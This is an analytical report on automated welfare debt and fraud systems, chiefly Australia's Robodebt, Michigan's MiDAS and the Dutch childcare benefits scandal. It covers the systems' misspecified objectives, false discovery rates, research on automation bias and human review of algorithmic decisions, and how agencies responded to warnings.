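In 2020 the government decided to compensate the victims, expecting a few thousand. By June 2026 it had paid 44,000 people, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). The disputed payments were at least €30,000 each. Compensation could not undo all the harm, because social workers had removed more than 1,600 children of affected parents from their homes, as Dutch News reports, and other families had lost their houses or broken up.

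The newspaper NRC reported in June 2026 that at least 20,000 of the 44,000 had not been victims. It relied on seven people closely involved and on internal emails and memos. The government had recognised these parents as victims because the tax authority appeared to have stopped their allowance without first sending a letter that gave them a chance to respond. Officials had warned from the start that the authority's records showed letters to many of them. State secretaries knew about the records but blocked their use. NRC's sources said that politicians and senior officials feared being accused of treating parents unfairly a second time.

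The government's audit service confirmed in 2026 that the records existed and saw no reason to doubt their accuracy. The finance ministry did not explicitly deny NRC's findings. It said that when compensation began, many people assumed the records were incomplete, so the government chose to believe parents who said they had received no letter. It also said it could not tell how many parents had been wrongly compensated without reassessing every file.

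If NRC's figure is right, nearly half of the people compensated did not qualify on the ground the government had used. Some may still have suffered in other ways, because a parent who received the letter could then lose a year's allowance over one missing receipt.

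## What the systems were built to achieve, and how often they were wrong

Nobody can say exactly how many people Robodebt billed wrongly. Before sending the first letter, DHS estimated how much money the scheme would bring in, but it kept no count of its mistakes. The estimate was far too high, and the same assumptions that inflated it also produced false debts.

### The right payment and the measured saving

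In *Debt by design*, Whiteford (2021) quotes the Australian government as saying it aimed to pay people their legal entitlement, "no more and no less". This is a fair summary of the law. An agency with this aim would count wrongly billing someone a dollar as a failure, just like missing a dollar it had overpaid. It would also look for people it had underpaid.

DHS's managers instead counted completed reviews and savings. Under the law, the error in a bill is the difference between the amount billed and the amount the person owed. If DHS had underpaid the person, the error is the bill plus the underpayment. The savings figure included whatever the person paid, even if they owed nothing. DHS billed the receptionist in the earlier example $6,793.80 when she owed nothing. If she had paid, DHS would have recorded the full amount as savings, in an entry that looked the same as one for a real debt.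 The entry would have stayed in the accounts unless she got the bill overturned.

DHS billed Deanna Amato for a little over $3,200 plus a 10% penalty, and she found out when it took her tax refund of about $1,700. After she went to court, DHS asked her employers what she had earned and cut the debt to $1.48. Documents released under freedom of information law later showed that DHS had underpaid her by $480. Whiteford says a government that was serious about paying people the right amount would have sent her a cheque.

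Even when a debt was correct, the government could end up with too much money. Services Australia gave the Senate the example of a man who mistakenly reported his pay after tax instead of before tax. This understated his income by $5,000, and he received $3,000 too much in Newstart. Whiteford calculated that the man had also paid $570 too much income tax, because Newstart was taxable. He had two years to correct a tax return, but DHS could go back seven years for the debt, so it could claim the $3,000 after he was too late to reclaim the tax.

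The other two agencies had similar incentives. Michigan's fund for unemployment penalties and interest grew about fiftyfold between 2011 and 2016, and Dutch agencies justified their spending on fraud control by the money it would bring in. False accusations that went unchallenged improved the agencies' finances, though this doesn't prove that anyone in either place wanted them.

### The 2015 savings estimate

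DHS based its estimate on 866,857 discrepancies from the three financial years between July 2010 and June 2013. The forecasts grew as later budgets extended the scheme to more years.

| Date | What the figure covers | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February 2015 | Gross savings, in a briefing to ministers | $1.2 billion |
| March 2015 | Gross savings, in the proposal to cabinet | $1.1 billion |
| May 2015 | The whole budget package, over five years | $1.7 billion |
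| Late 2016 | Net savings from a second package | $3.7 billion |
| 2014-15 to 2021-22 | Total savings budgeted for the scheme | $4.772 billion |
| 2014-15 to 2021-22 | Estimated savings delivered, before costs | $406 million |

The last two figures come from the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). The scheme delivered about 8.5% of what the government had budgeted, which was less than it cost to run and wind up.

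The proposal to cabinet implied savings of about $1,270 for every discrepancy on the list, including any that turned out to involve no debt. In the overview reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, the royal commission attributed this optimism to a belief that hundreds of thousands of discrepancies must mean a great deal of money could be recovered. But a discrepancy did not necessarily mean an overpayment, and DHS had already reviewed about 20,000 files for each of those years, choosing the ones with the largest gaps and the strongest signs of overpayment. Those files had probably yielded most of the money.

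Whiteford thought the planned increase in reviews, from 20,000 a year to 20,000 a week, should have worried somebody, because it meant that either most of the new cases were spurious or DHS had previously been running the benefit system extremely badly.

DHS also assumed that far more people would respond than had in the 2015 pilot, and that they would do nearly all the work online. The forecast depended on staff savings, which were reduced when DHS had to hire many people to answer questions. The low response rate did not have a similar effect on the number of debts, because DHS averaged the income of people who didn't reply.

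In 2014, before it put the proposal to cabinet, DHS compared averaged debts with debts that staff had calculated manually and found that just over 95% differed. Brogan (2023), in *Robodebt*, an article for the Australian Greens, reports that the averaged debts were 13% higher overall. Brogan is a party volunteer and the figure needs a better source, but it is compatible with the 95% figure. If two people each owe $1,000 and DHS bills one of them $2,260 and the other nothing, both amounts are badly wrong but the total is only 13% too high, so a budget official who looked only at the total could find the method tolerable.

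Bajkowski (2022) reports in *Finance tried to kill robodebt go-live* that cabinet documents show senior ministers had serious misgivings about key financial assumptions before the scheme became policy. The commission concluded that the projected savings were still a fundamental reason for the decision to put the scheme in the budget, when it was barely developed and DHS had not tested it adequately. Finn Pratt, then head of DSS, testified that choosing between possible savings involved judging whether they would be "worth the political pain".

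The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that both agencies write down the basis for such assumptions, including where the data came from, and give this to the finance department so that it can test them. This would have fairly easily exposed the confusion between discrepancies and debts, but it would not have changed what counted as a saving.

### Four faults in the specification

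"Misspecification" covers several different faults in these systems, and fixing one would have left the others in place.

The law required a person's actual earnings in each fortnight, but Robodebt used an average, which was an invalid proxy because it rarely matched them. The remedy is better information, such as payslips or the employer's payroll records.

Michigan's accounts lacked any cost for a false accusation. If the agency classed an overpayment of $1,000 as a mistake, it could recover $1,000. If it classed the same overpayment as fraud, it could demand $5,000, because the penalty was four times the overpayment. Suppose a correct fraud finding is worth G to the agency and a false one costs it C. If the probability of fraud is p, the agency gains on average from accusing the person when:

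p > C ÷ (C + G)

If a false accusation is four times as bad as a correct one is good, the agency should be more than 80% sure of fraud before accusing someone. If a false accusation does no harm, any chance of fraud is enough. Nobody is known to have used such a formula to set MiDAS's rules, but treating a missed deadline as fraud makes sense only if false accusations do very little harm. To correct this, an agency has to count the harm it does to people, or at least subtract reversed fraud findings from its results.

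Robodebt also treated a screening signal as a decision. Before 2015, a discrepancy was a reason to open a file, but under Robodebt it became a debt if the person didn't explain it. After the February 2017 redesign, about 48% of the people who received an initial letter ended up with no debt, according to the Attorney-General's Department. That makes a discrepancy a very poor basis for billing people who don't reply, though it could be acceptable as a reason to start an investigation, since the half who owe nothing would have some trouble and then hear no more about it. The government could have kept the same discrepancy list if officers had continued to investigate.

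Michigan reserved its fraud penalties for people who meant to mislead the agency, but MiDAS's code left out this condition, and the software had no way to determine intent. Even perfect weekly wage records would have shown only how much each person had been overpaid. The agency needed either an official to decide whether each person meant to mislead it, or a rule limiting MiDAS to finding overpayments, not fraud.

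The Dutch case is harder to classify. Citizenship was another invalid proxy, in this case for lawful residence. But officials had chosen the all-or-nothing repayment rule, and the Council of State accepted it until 2019. Before then, a tester comparing the tax authority's calculations with the law as the court read it would have found nothing wrong.

### Why a good test can accuse mostly innocent people

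A system with none of these faults can still lead to many false accusations when fraud is rare. Suppose an agency checks 100,000 people, 5% of whom have committed fraud, with a system that catches 90% of the fraud and wrongly flags 10% of the innocent. It would flag 4,500 people who committed fraud and 9,500 who did not.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Committed fraud | 4,500 | 500 | 5,000 |
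| Did not commit fraud | 9,500 | 85,500 | 95,000 |
| Total | 14,000 | 86,000 | 100,000 |

The system is right about 90,000 people, so the agency could truthfully call it 90% accurate. But if the agency treats every flag as an accusation, 9,500 of its 14,000 accusations are wrong. This share, 68%, is called the false discovery rate. It is easy to confuse with the false positive rate, which is the share of innocent people the system flags and is only 10% in this example.

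The difference arises because there are 19 innocent people for every person who committed fraud. If p is the share of people who committed fraud, c the share of them the system catches and f the share of innocent people it flags, then:

False discovery rate = (1 − p)f ÷ [(1 − p)f + pc]

The same system has a false discovery rate of 10% if half of the people checked have committed fraud, 31% if a fifth have, and 92% if only one in a hundred has. An agency that starts with its most suspicious cases and then extends the same check to everyone else should therefore expect a larger share of its accusations to be wrong. DHS extended its checks in this way, from the 20,000 riskiest discrepancies a year to the whole list.

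Robodebt billed people for debts without formally finding them guilty of fraud, but ministers often talked about debt and fraud together. In December 2016 Alan Tudge, the human services minister, said of people cheating the system that "you may end up in prison". According to evidence before the royal commission, welfare fraud in Australia was minuscule. When fraud is that rare, even a very good fraud detector would mostly flag innocent people.

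To lower the false discovery rate in the example to 10% and still catch 4,500 people, the system could wrongly flag only 500 of the 95,000 innocent people, or about one in 190. Few systems that use wage records could be this accurate. It is much easier to treat the 14,000 flags as a list of people to check, so that an innocent person who is flagged has to answer questions but does not get a bill.

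### What appeals and reversals measure

Agencies rarely know how many of their accusations are wrong. They do know how many people appeal and how many decisions they have reversed, and people often quote these figures as if they were error rates.

Suppose that in the example 10% of the 9,500 innocent people appeal and 90% of those appeals succeed. Of the 4,500 people who did commit fraud, 2% appeal and 10% of those appeals succeed. In total, 864 of the 1,040 appeals succeed.

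| Measure | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Appeal success rate | 864 of 1,040 appeals | 83% |
| Reversal rate | 864 of 14,000 accusations | 6% |
| Population error rate | 9,500 of 14,000 accusations | 68% |

The agency could correctly say that only 6% of its accusations had been overturned, and a critic could correctly reply that 83% of appeals succeeded, but neither figure is the share of accusations that were wrong. The appeal success rate covers only people who thought their case was good enough to appeal. The reversal rate depends mostly on how many people appeal, so an agency could lower it by making appeals harder.

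Some reversal rates count only the decisions that the agency re-examined. Michigan's 2017 review produced such a rate, but it covered nearly every unappealed finding, so the result was closer than usual to the error rate across all decisions. However, the review counted accusations that the agency could not prove, and not all of those were false.

In the example, 12,960 people never appeal, and 8,550 of them (66%) are innocent, almost the same share as among everyone accused (68%). The lack of an appeal is therefore almost no evidence that an accusation is true. It would be stronger evidence if nearly all innocent people appealed and won, but that was unlikely under Robodebt. The debt notices did not explain the calculation. According to Whiteford, 52% of the reviews that produced a debt between 2016 and 2019 concerned people who no longer received payments, and many people reportedly paid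 because they could not get their old wage records.

An accusation can also be partly right, as when a person owes a different amount, or owes the full amount but made an honest mistake. According to the agency, most of the people whose fraud findings Michigan reversed had been overpaid. Their cases would count as errors in a study of fraud findings but not necessarily in a study of overpayments.

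### What is known about Robodebt's error rate

Several percentages have been used to describe Robodebt's accuracy, and they measure different things.

| Figure | What it measures | Why it isn't the error rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Just over 95% | Averaged debts that differed from the manual figure in 2014 | Includes small differences and debts that were too low |
| About 20% | Initial letters from July to December 2016 that led to no debt | Counts letters, and treats every debt as correct |
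| About 48% | People who received an initial letter after February 2017 but had no debt | Has the same problem |
| 33% | Debts reduced to zero on review, as reported to Tudge in March 2017 | Seems to cover only reviewed debts, and leaves out partial reductions |
| Nearly 70% | Debts based wholly or partly on averaging | Describes the method, not the result |

DHS had said that about 80% of its letters led to a debt, and in early 2017 critics publicly called the other 20% an error rate. DHS denied this, with some justification, because a letter asking about a discrepancy is not yet a demand for money. But some of the debts were wrong too, because most of them relied on averaging. The critics' figure included only people who had managed to show that they owed nothing, and left out those who owed nothing but hadn't managed to show it.

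If averaging played a part in 70% of Robodebt debts, and 95% of those differed from the correct amount, as in the 2014 comparison, then about two-thirds of all the debts were for the wrong amount. Nearly 687,000 reviews led to a debt between 2016 and 2019, so this would be more than 450,000 wrong debts. This rough estimate assumes that the 2014 cases were typical of later ones, and it leaves out errors in debts that did not involve averaging. It also does not measure how many people owed nothing.

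The court case did not settle this, because a debt based only on averaged tax data was unlawful even if the person owed the money. DHS lacked the evidence to prove the debt. In late 2019, the government faced recalculating more than 500,000 debts by hand, which would have produced something close to a true error rate. In 2020 it decided instead to refund or cancel every debt that relied on averaging. This was much quicker, and fairer to people who could no longer have proved what they earned, but some refunds went to people who owed some or all of the money, and there is probably no longer any way to find out how many.

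### Were these failures of specification at all?

Whiteford argues that Robodebt was really meant to reduce the budget deficit, and that it was not a mistake in design or implementation. The government presented it as a way to protect the integrity of the benefit system, but he points out that overpayments do not seem to have been growing before the scheme began. The government was also paying for an expensive upgrade of Centrelink's computers from within the same portfolio, so the savings arguably helped to fund it. If he is right, the software did what the government wanted, and the term "misspecification" wrongly implies that the policy was accidental.

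Considerable evidence supports him. The royal commission found that some senior officials knew the proposal would mislead cabinet about averaging. InQueensland's *Robodebt bureaucrats ‘not troubled’ by accuracy doubts raised over welfare debts* (2022) reports that a lawyer for the commission suggested to Kathryn Campbell, the former head of DHS, that she was not concerned about averaging producing faulty debts. The Canberra Times' *Robodebt rolled out despite pilot problems* reports that the commissioner, Catherine Holmes, suggested a "cynical view" to Jayson Ryman, one of the officials who devised the scheme. In this view, DHS had gone ahead because the pilot showed that most people would not respond, and it could then raise debts against them. Ryman denied this and said DHS had wanted people to engage. Both suggestions were put to witnesses for a response, and they carry less weight than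 the commission's findings.

Other evidence suggests that some officials were genuinely confused. In 2014, Ryman's branch cited a section of the Social Security Act that allows a form of averaging in specific circumstances, and took it as permission to average generally. The commission called this a complete misunderstanding, but found no evidence that Ryman or his manager, Scott Britton, knew at the time that the scheme's use of averaging was unlawful. The New Daily's *Senior official admits ‘flawed assumptions’ underpinned robodebt* (2023) reports that Elizabeth Bundy, who ran DHS's internal reviews in 2017, testified to a view within the department that tax data could be relied on. The Australian Public Service Commission concluded that some officials had relied too heavily on assumptions and entrenched legal views.

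The National Anti-Corruption Commission examined whether particular people had engaged in serious corrupt conduct in connection with specific events. It did not try to decide whether the scheme as a whole was honest, so its findings cannot settle that question.

The scheme's financial failure also counts against a purely cynical explanation. Officials who only wanted revenue and understood the data are unlikely to have promised more than ten times what the scheme delivered. They seem to have believed in many debts that did not exist. Robodebt was therefore probably a mixture of error and indifference when it began in 2015. Its continuation after early 2017 is much harder to explain as a mistake, because by then newspapers had reported the problem with averaging.

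Robodebt counts as objective misspecification if the standard is the law, because the system pursued something other than the right payment, whatever its designers intended. The term fits less well if the standard is what the system's owners wanted. A designer who wants correct debts but writes a bad formula has misspecified the objective, whereas a minister or official who wants savings and accepts wrong debts to get them has a different goal from the law's, which a programmer can carry out perfectly.

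The choice of remedy depends on this distinction. Comparing automated debts with manual ones will correct an honest mistake, because the people who made it want to know. DHS ran such a comparison in 2014, found that nearly all the averaged debts differed from the manual ones, and went ahead anyway. More testing by the same department would probably have achieved little unless somebody outside it could see the results and stop the scheme. It might also have helped if DHS had subtracted every overturned debt, and the cost of correcting it, from the savings it counted. Managers who cared only about the budget would then have had a reason to care about accuracy.

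There is less evidence about what Michigan officials wanted. The agency rejected its consultants' advice to warn claimants plainly and have an examiner review each decision, but it may have wanted more penalties or just fewer staff. Dutch officials did intend to recover whole allowances, and after the Council of State's rulings they had good reason to think the law required it. Better software tests would not have helped Dutch parents, who needed the court or parliament to change the rule.

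## What human reviewers do with a computer's recommendation

Even a careful reviewer would have had to apply the Dutch repayment rule, because an official checking individual cases cannot change a bad law. Many of the Australian and Michigan errors were easier to catch. An officer with the receptionist's payroll records would have quickly seen that she stopped work in December. Whether more officers would have prevented most of the false accusations depends on how people respond when a computer has already given them an answer.

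Often there was no human reviewer. Under the OCI, DHS billed most people before any official had looked at their case, and Michigan's computer decided 40,195 of the fraud findings that the agency later re-examined. Automation bias cannot explain those errors, because no person took part in the decisions.

In other cases an official took part but could not, or did not, disagree with the computer. The agency later overturned 44% of the Michigan findings that had gone to an investigator. Automation bias may explain some of these findings, but case files rarely show why an official agreed. The DHS officer who decided that Ms H had worked all year may have trusted the tax record too much, searched her file too quickly, or followed the kind of instruction that the whistleblower described. In an experiment, by contrast, the researchers know the right answer and control what each person sees.

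### Following a wrong answer and missing what the computer leaves out

Automation bias takes two forms, which researchers call commission errors and omission errors (Green, 2021, *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*). An examiner makes a commission error by following the computer against other evidence, such as by accepting a tax record that shows a full year's work despite having a resignation letter dated November. An officer working through a list of suspected overpayments is likely to make omission errors by missing people the agency has underpaid, because they are not on the list. DHS, for example, had underpaid Deanna Amato while it was pursuing her for a debt.

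People can also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, and reject a computer's advice when it is better than their own judgement. The same reviewers may do both, so the number of times they disagree with the computer says little about how good they are. In the earlier example, a system made 14,000 accusations, of which 9,500 were false. Suppose three agencies handle them differently:

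| What reviewers do | False accusations left | Correct accusations left | False discovery rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 9,500 | 4,500 | 68% |
| Cancel 30% of all accusations at random | 6,650 | 3,150 | 68% |
| Cancel 80% of the false ones and 10% of the correct ones | 1,900 | 4,050 | 32% |

The random reviewers cancel 4,200 accusations and would look vigilant in a management report, but the remaining accusations are no more reliable than before. The better reviewers can tell many false accusations from correct ones, though they still leave 1,900 innocent people accused.

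### Experiments with civil servants, police and child-protection staff

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands to compare automation bias with selective adherence, which means following advice when it fits a stereotype. In the first, 605 people saw a prediction of how well a teacher would perform and other evidence that contradicted it. Some were told an algorithm had made the prediction, and others were told a human expert had. Those who were told it came from an algorithm were no more likely to follow it than those who were told it came from an expert.

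The second experiment, with 904 people, also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow advice, whether from an algorithm or an expert, when it predicted poor performance by a teacher from a negatively stereotyped minority. The third experiment repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants and found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. This experiment took place shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, and the researchers suggest that it had made officials more alert to discrimination. This is plausible, but they had no comparable group of civil servants from before the scandal.

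These results don't rule out automation bias, because the experiments tested whether people trust an algorithm more than a human expert. Someone who trusts both too much would show no bias on that test. The finding on stereotypes is worrying for benefit offices, where an official who half expects foreign families to cheat may accept a high risk score for one of them but question the same score for a Dutch family.

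Police officers also seem to follow advice selectively. *Can explainable ai mitigate decision-making errors induced by algorithms* (Selten, 2021) studied whether explanations reduce such errors in police work. A 2023 article by Selten and two supervisors reports that Dutch officers followed a mock policing system's recommendations when they matched the officers' professional judgement. Explaining the recommendations did not change how much the officers trusted them. Officers like these would catch a computer's error that struck them as odd, but not one based on an assumption they shared.

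The best evidence that staff can catch errors comes from real decisions in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff on a child-abuse hotline there decide which reports to investigate, and a computer shows them a score for the risk that the child will be removed from home within two years. A technical fault made some of the scores wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga et al., 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even if they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. The staff had other information about the family, including what the caller had said. This was not a controlled experiment, and staff did not catch every wrong score. But the result is more relevant to a benefit office than most laboratory studies because these were experienced people doing their normal jobs.

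### Caseworkers with advice from a language model

In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles who help people apply for food assistance. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the rules. A control group of 31 worked alone. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question, and the researchers set the share of correct suggestions in advance, from 53% to 100%.

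The control group got 49% of the questions right. Caseworkers with the best chatbots, which were right at least 96% of the time, scored 76%, and even those with the worst chatbots scored 57%. But the averages conceal how much damage a wrong suggestion did. On 35 questions for which the researchers had used wrong suggestions, the shares of correct answers were:

| Questions | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
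| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 75% | 85% | 30% |
| Medium | 54% | 79% | 22% |
| Hard | 22% | 68% | 13% |

Most caseworkers answered the easy questions correctly until a chatbot suggested wrong answers. Only four of the 35 questions were easy, so the 30% figure is rough, but wrong suggestions led to worse answers at every level of difficulty.

Caseworkers also ignored a lot of good advice. On hard questions, those whose chatbot was always right answered only 65% correctly. Caseworkers' opinions of their chatbot's accuracy had almost no relation to its real accuracy (a correlation of 0.04), and they agreed with good and bad chatbots about equally often. They also didn't seem to do much extra checking, since they took a median of 37 seconds per question, compared with 38 seconds for people who had no suggestions.

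These caseworkers advise applicants and do not decide claims. Gosciak and colleagues had also asked them not to look anything up, and 37% failed a test of whether they were reading the instructions carefully. The researchers kept those people in the main results because caseworkers are often distracted in real life too. The experiment is a fair guide to how a busy person compares a computer's answer with their own memory, but a weaker guide to what an official who has the claimant's payslips would do.

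Computers can also help officials gather evidence. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, worked with Colorado's labour department on a language model that drafts questions for claimants and employers when it is unclear why somebody left a job. Eight adjudicators, the officials who decide unemployment claims, worked on 200 old cases. The researchers randomised the weeks in which the adjudicators used the model. Senior staff then compared the questionnaires without knowing which ones the model had helped write.

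All eight adjudicators called the tool useful, but on average it did not improve their questionnaires and saved them only four seconds each, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two who said it often suggested topics they would have missed did write better questionnaires with it. An agency that had relied on a satisfaction survey would have concluded that the tool was a success. Unlike MiDAS, the tool left the judgement to officials, who edited its questions and would still have had to decide the claim.

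### A warning that the AI might discriminate

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes an experiment with 1,411 recruitment and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose one applicant to hire or lend to from each of 12 pairs, and earned more for choosing well. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to pay back.

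The researchers randomly assigned the professionals to work with no AI, a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. They warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. This warning made no difference to how often people followed the advice. Without AI, the professionals slightly favoured women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI they discriminated against women and against Italians.

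Even when the AI rated one applicant clearly above the other, people chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, which Gaudeul and colleagues describe as algorithm aversion. As a result, participants with AI advice earned no more than those without it. A reviewer can therefore ignore most of a computer's advice and still pick up its bias, so frequent disagreement with the computer does not prove that an agency's review is independent.

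The researchers also conclude that people followed the generic AI more when its recommendations matched their preferences. The study's figures only weakly support this, because the professionals' stated preferences influenced their choices about as much with either AI as without one.

### Green's argument against relying on human oversight

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that a rule requiring human oversight can do harm by making a bad system look acceptable. The argument runs roughly as follows:

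1. Many policies let an agency use an algorithm as long as a person oversees its decisions. Of the 41 policy documents Green examined, 20 restrict decisions made "solely" by computer, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human involvement.
2. Oversight protects people only if the overseers can recognise bad outputs and correct them.
3. Most research suggests that they can't do this reliably.
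4. The policy reassures lawmakers and the public anyway, so agencies adopt systems that they should have improved or abandoned.
5. When such a system does harm, its managers and sellers can blame the official who was supposed to be overseeing it.

For the third step, Green cites evidence that judges in several parts of the United States often overrode a computer's recommendation to release defendants, and treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Police in London thought a facial recognition system's matches were right three times as often as they actually were. Training reduces automation bias but does not remove it.

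The fourth step rests partly on a Wisconsin case in which the state's supreme court allowed judges to consider a defendant's risk score when sentencing if they also used their own discretion. The court upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that the score is useless if it never changes a sentence, and that if it does change some, the judge's discretion has not prevented it from influencing them.

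A case in Detroit illustrates the fifth step. Police arrested an innocent man after a false facial recognition match, and both the police chief and the companies behind the software blamed the investigators. The chief also said the system was wrong 96% of the time.

The third step is the easiest to dispute. The hotline staff in Allegheny County did recognise many wrong scores, as Green acknowledges. Green also argues that agencies adopt algorithms because they predict better than people, so overseers have to judge something more accurate than themselves. This is a real problem for a judge with a risk score, since nobody yet knows what the defendant will do. It hardly applies to Robodebt, because the receptionist's earnings in each fortnight were already a fact, and an officer with her payslips would have been far more accurate than the computer. Human review should therefore work better for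 debts than for predictions, provided the officer can get the records.

One reply to the second step is that oversight has other purposes. *Better together*, an article on the European Union's AI Act, links human oversight to accountability and empathy as well as to correcting bias. An official who could see that Ms G was about to give birth might have delayed her bill even if the amount was right. Green could accept this and still object that an official with no power over the system is the wrong person to hold accountable.

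Green supports the fourth step with examples rather than a comparison of places with and without such policies, so it is hard to say how often the promise of human oversight gets a bad system approved. That promise does not seem to have been important in Michigan, where the state openly described MiDAS as designed to work without people. The argument fits the Dutch model better, because an official handled every case it selected but had no way of knowing what the score was based on.

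European institutions now accept much of this. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) warns that merely including a person is unlikely to prevent wrongful results and should not be a way to deflect accountability. The AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems and explicitly mentions automation bias (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025, *Automation Bias in the AI Act*). But officials who know about the bias may still have it. The recruiters and bankers received a specific warning about their AI and still followed its recommendations as often as those of the fair AI.

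Green would keep the human reviewer, but proposes that an agency first justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and show by experiment that its staff can oversee it. The public or an elected body would then approve or reject the plan. People should do more of the work the more a decision needs individual judgement and the less reliable the algorithm is. By that standard, Michigan should never have let MiDAS decide whether somebody meant to lie.

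DHS would have had to write such a justification in 2015, but it would have been of little use unless someone outside the department could check it. The same was true of the department's comparison of averaged and manual debts.

### When review works

Six conditions seem to matter, and the evidence for them is uneven.

| Condition | Support from experiments | Support from the benefit cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
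| Evidence that does not come from the computer | Indirect | Strong |
| Reasons for the flag | Mixed, with some harmful effects | Some |
| Enough time | Some | Some |
| Authority to overrule | Not enough by itself | Strong |
| No penalty for overruling | Not tested directly | Some |
| Feedback on mistakes | Not tested directly | Some |

Independent evidence probably matters most. The hotline staff had it and did fairly well, while the Los Angeles caseworkers had only their memories and did badly. But these were different people doing different work, and neither study gave some reviewers more evidence than others. The benefit cases are clearer evidence. Michigan's investigators often missed errors caused by averaging, which even a sceptical reviewer cannot find with only the quarterly total.

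It also helps if reviewers form their own view before they see the computer's recommendation. Green cites experiments in which people made better use of an algorithm after making a preliminary decision. A benefit officer could work out a claimant's earnings from payslips before looking at the computer's figure.

In experiments, explanations have often made people trust wrong advice more, although the Dutch officials who were given no reasons for a flag were clearly worse off for it. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports on 46 physicians who answered medical questions first alone and then with a language model, which raised their accuracy from 71% to 83%. When the physician had been wrong and the model was right, they adopted its answer 77% of the time if it came with a supporting citation and 34% if it didn't. When the physician had been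 right and the model was wrong, they resisted its answer only 35% of the time with a citation, compared with 92% without. The gap is very large, though the answers with citations may also have differed in other ways.

The kind of reason the computer gives probably matters. "Income pattern consistent with undeclared work" sounds authoritative but gives an officer nothing specific to check. An officer who reads "The employer reported one payment period, from 1 July to 30 June" would know to ask the employer whether those dates are right. This is a guess, because none of these experiments compared the two kinds of reason, but it fits how the old DHS procedure worked.

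Earlier studies cited in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* found that time pressure and complex tasks may make people rely too much on a computer. The Colorado trial gives weak evidence that having enough time also helps people who work without a computer's recommendation. Its adjudicators had no backlog. When they worked without the model, senior staff preferred their questionnaires to the ones the department had originally sent in 56% of comparisons, and preferred the department's in 26%. The adjudicators may also have been better than average, or have taken more care because researchers were watching.

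A reviewer without authority to overrule the computer cannot correct its mistakes. But authority is not enough, since the American judges had plenty of it and often used it badly. Penalties for overruling the computer are harder to study, because they are often just extra work, such as the manager's approval that Michigan's consultants wanted examiners to get before rejecting a decision. Allegheny County had a similar requirement and its staff overrode wrong scores anyway, which suggests that extra work does not always deter reviewers. Pressure from an employer may be stronger. Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 of the European recruiters and bankers and found that they saw themselves as representing their company and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. At DHS, an officer who spent an afternoon tracing an old employer would have added little to the department's count of reviews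 or savings.

An agency can protect officials who disagree with the computer and still hold them accountable. Experiments have found that people show less automation bias when they expect to answer to others for their decisions. The difficulty is making officials answer for wrong decisions whether they agreed or disagreed with the computer.

Reviewers can only learn from their decisions if somebody tells them the outcome. The European professionals complained that they could not tell whether their choices, or the AI's, had turned out well, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases, which is sensible but was not tested in the experiment.

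Appeals give benefit offices poor feedback because so few people appeal. Colorado's unemployment system gets better feedback from state and federal teams, which check a random sample of decisions every quarter, including those nobody has disputed.

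## How agencies answered warnings that the system was wrong

Eight months before the first full phase of Robodebt, people began telling DHS and DSS that averaging was unreliable and probably unlawful. The warnings continued until the government abandoned the method five years later. The agencies did not need a random sample of decisions to discover these problems.

| Date | Who gave the warning | Who received it | What they did |
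| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November and December 2014 | DSS policy staff and a lawyer | DSS managers | Waited until January to tell DHS |
| January 2015 | DSS | DHS | Took the word "averaging" out of the proposal |
| Early 2016 and January 2017 | Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer | Her managers, then the head of DHS | Kept the method |
| From 2016 | Tribunal members | DHS | Accepted each ruling for that person only |
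| From December 2016 | Journalists and welfare groups | Ministers and DHS | Improved the letters and website |
| 2017 | The tax office | DHS | Refused to stop using the data |
| August 2018 | Clayton Utz, a law firm | DSS | Left the advice in draft |
| March 2019 | A government solicitor | DHS | Dropped one woman's debt |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General | The government | Ended averaging two months later |

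### The legal advice of 2014

In October 2014, DHS officials described their idea to DSS, whose support they needed because it was responsible for social security law. Two DSS officials who attended the meetings later described their reactions to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. One had found the proposal laughable and the other had found it so bad that he wanted to swear, but neither let DHS know.

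On 7 November David Mason, an acting director at DSS, put the objections in writing. He wrote that averaging did not follow the law's fortnightly income test, so it was unclear how an official could validly decide that anybody owed the resulting debt. He could not see how the government would defend such a decision in a tribunal or court, especially when DHS had the power to ask employers for the real figures. He concluded that DSS would not be able to let any of these debts "reach a tribunal", and that somebody would have to investigate properly whenever a person asked for a review.

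A DSS lawyer gave formal advice on 18 December, seven weeks after a colleague started asking for it. The lawyer advised, in a single sentence, that a debt calculated by averaging "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". This was more tentative than Mason had been. Murray Kimber, a DSS branch manager, had planned to take the proposal "off the table" and tell DHS once the advice arrived. But the Christmas shutdown had apparently begun by then, and nobody told DHS before the holiday.

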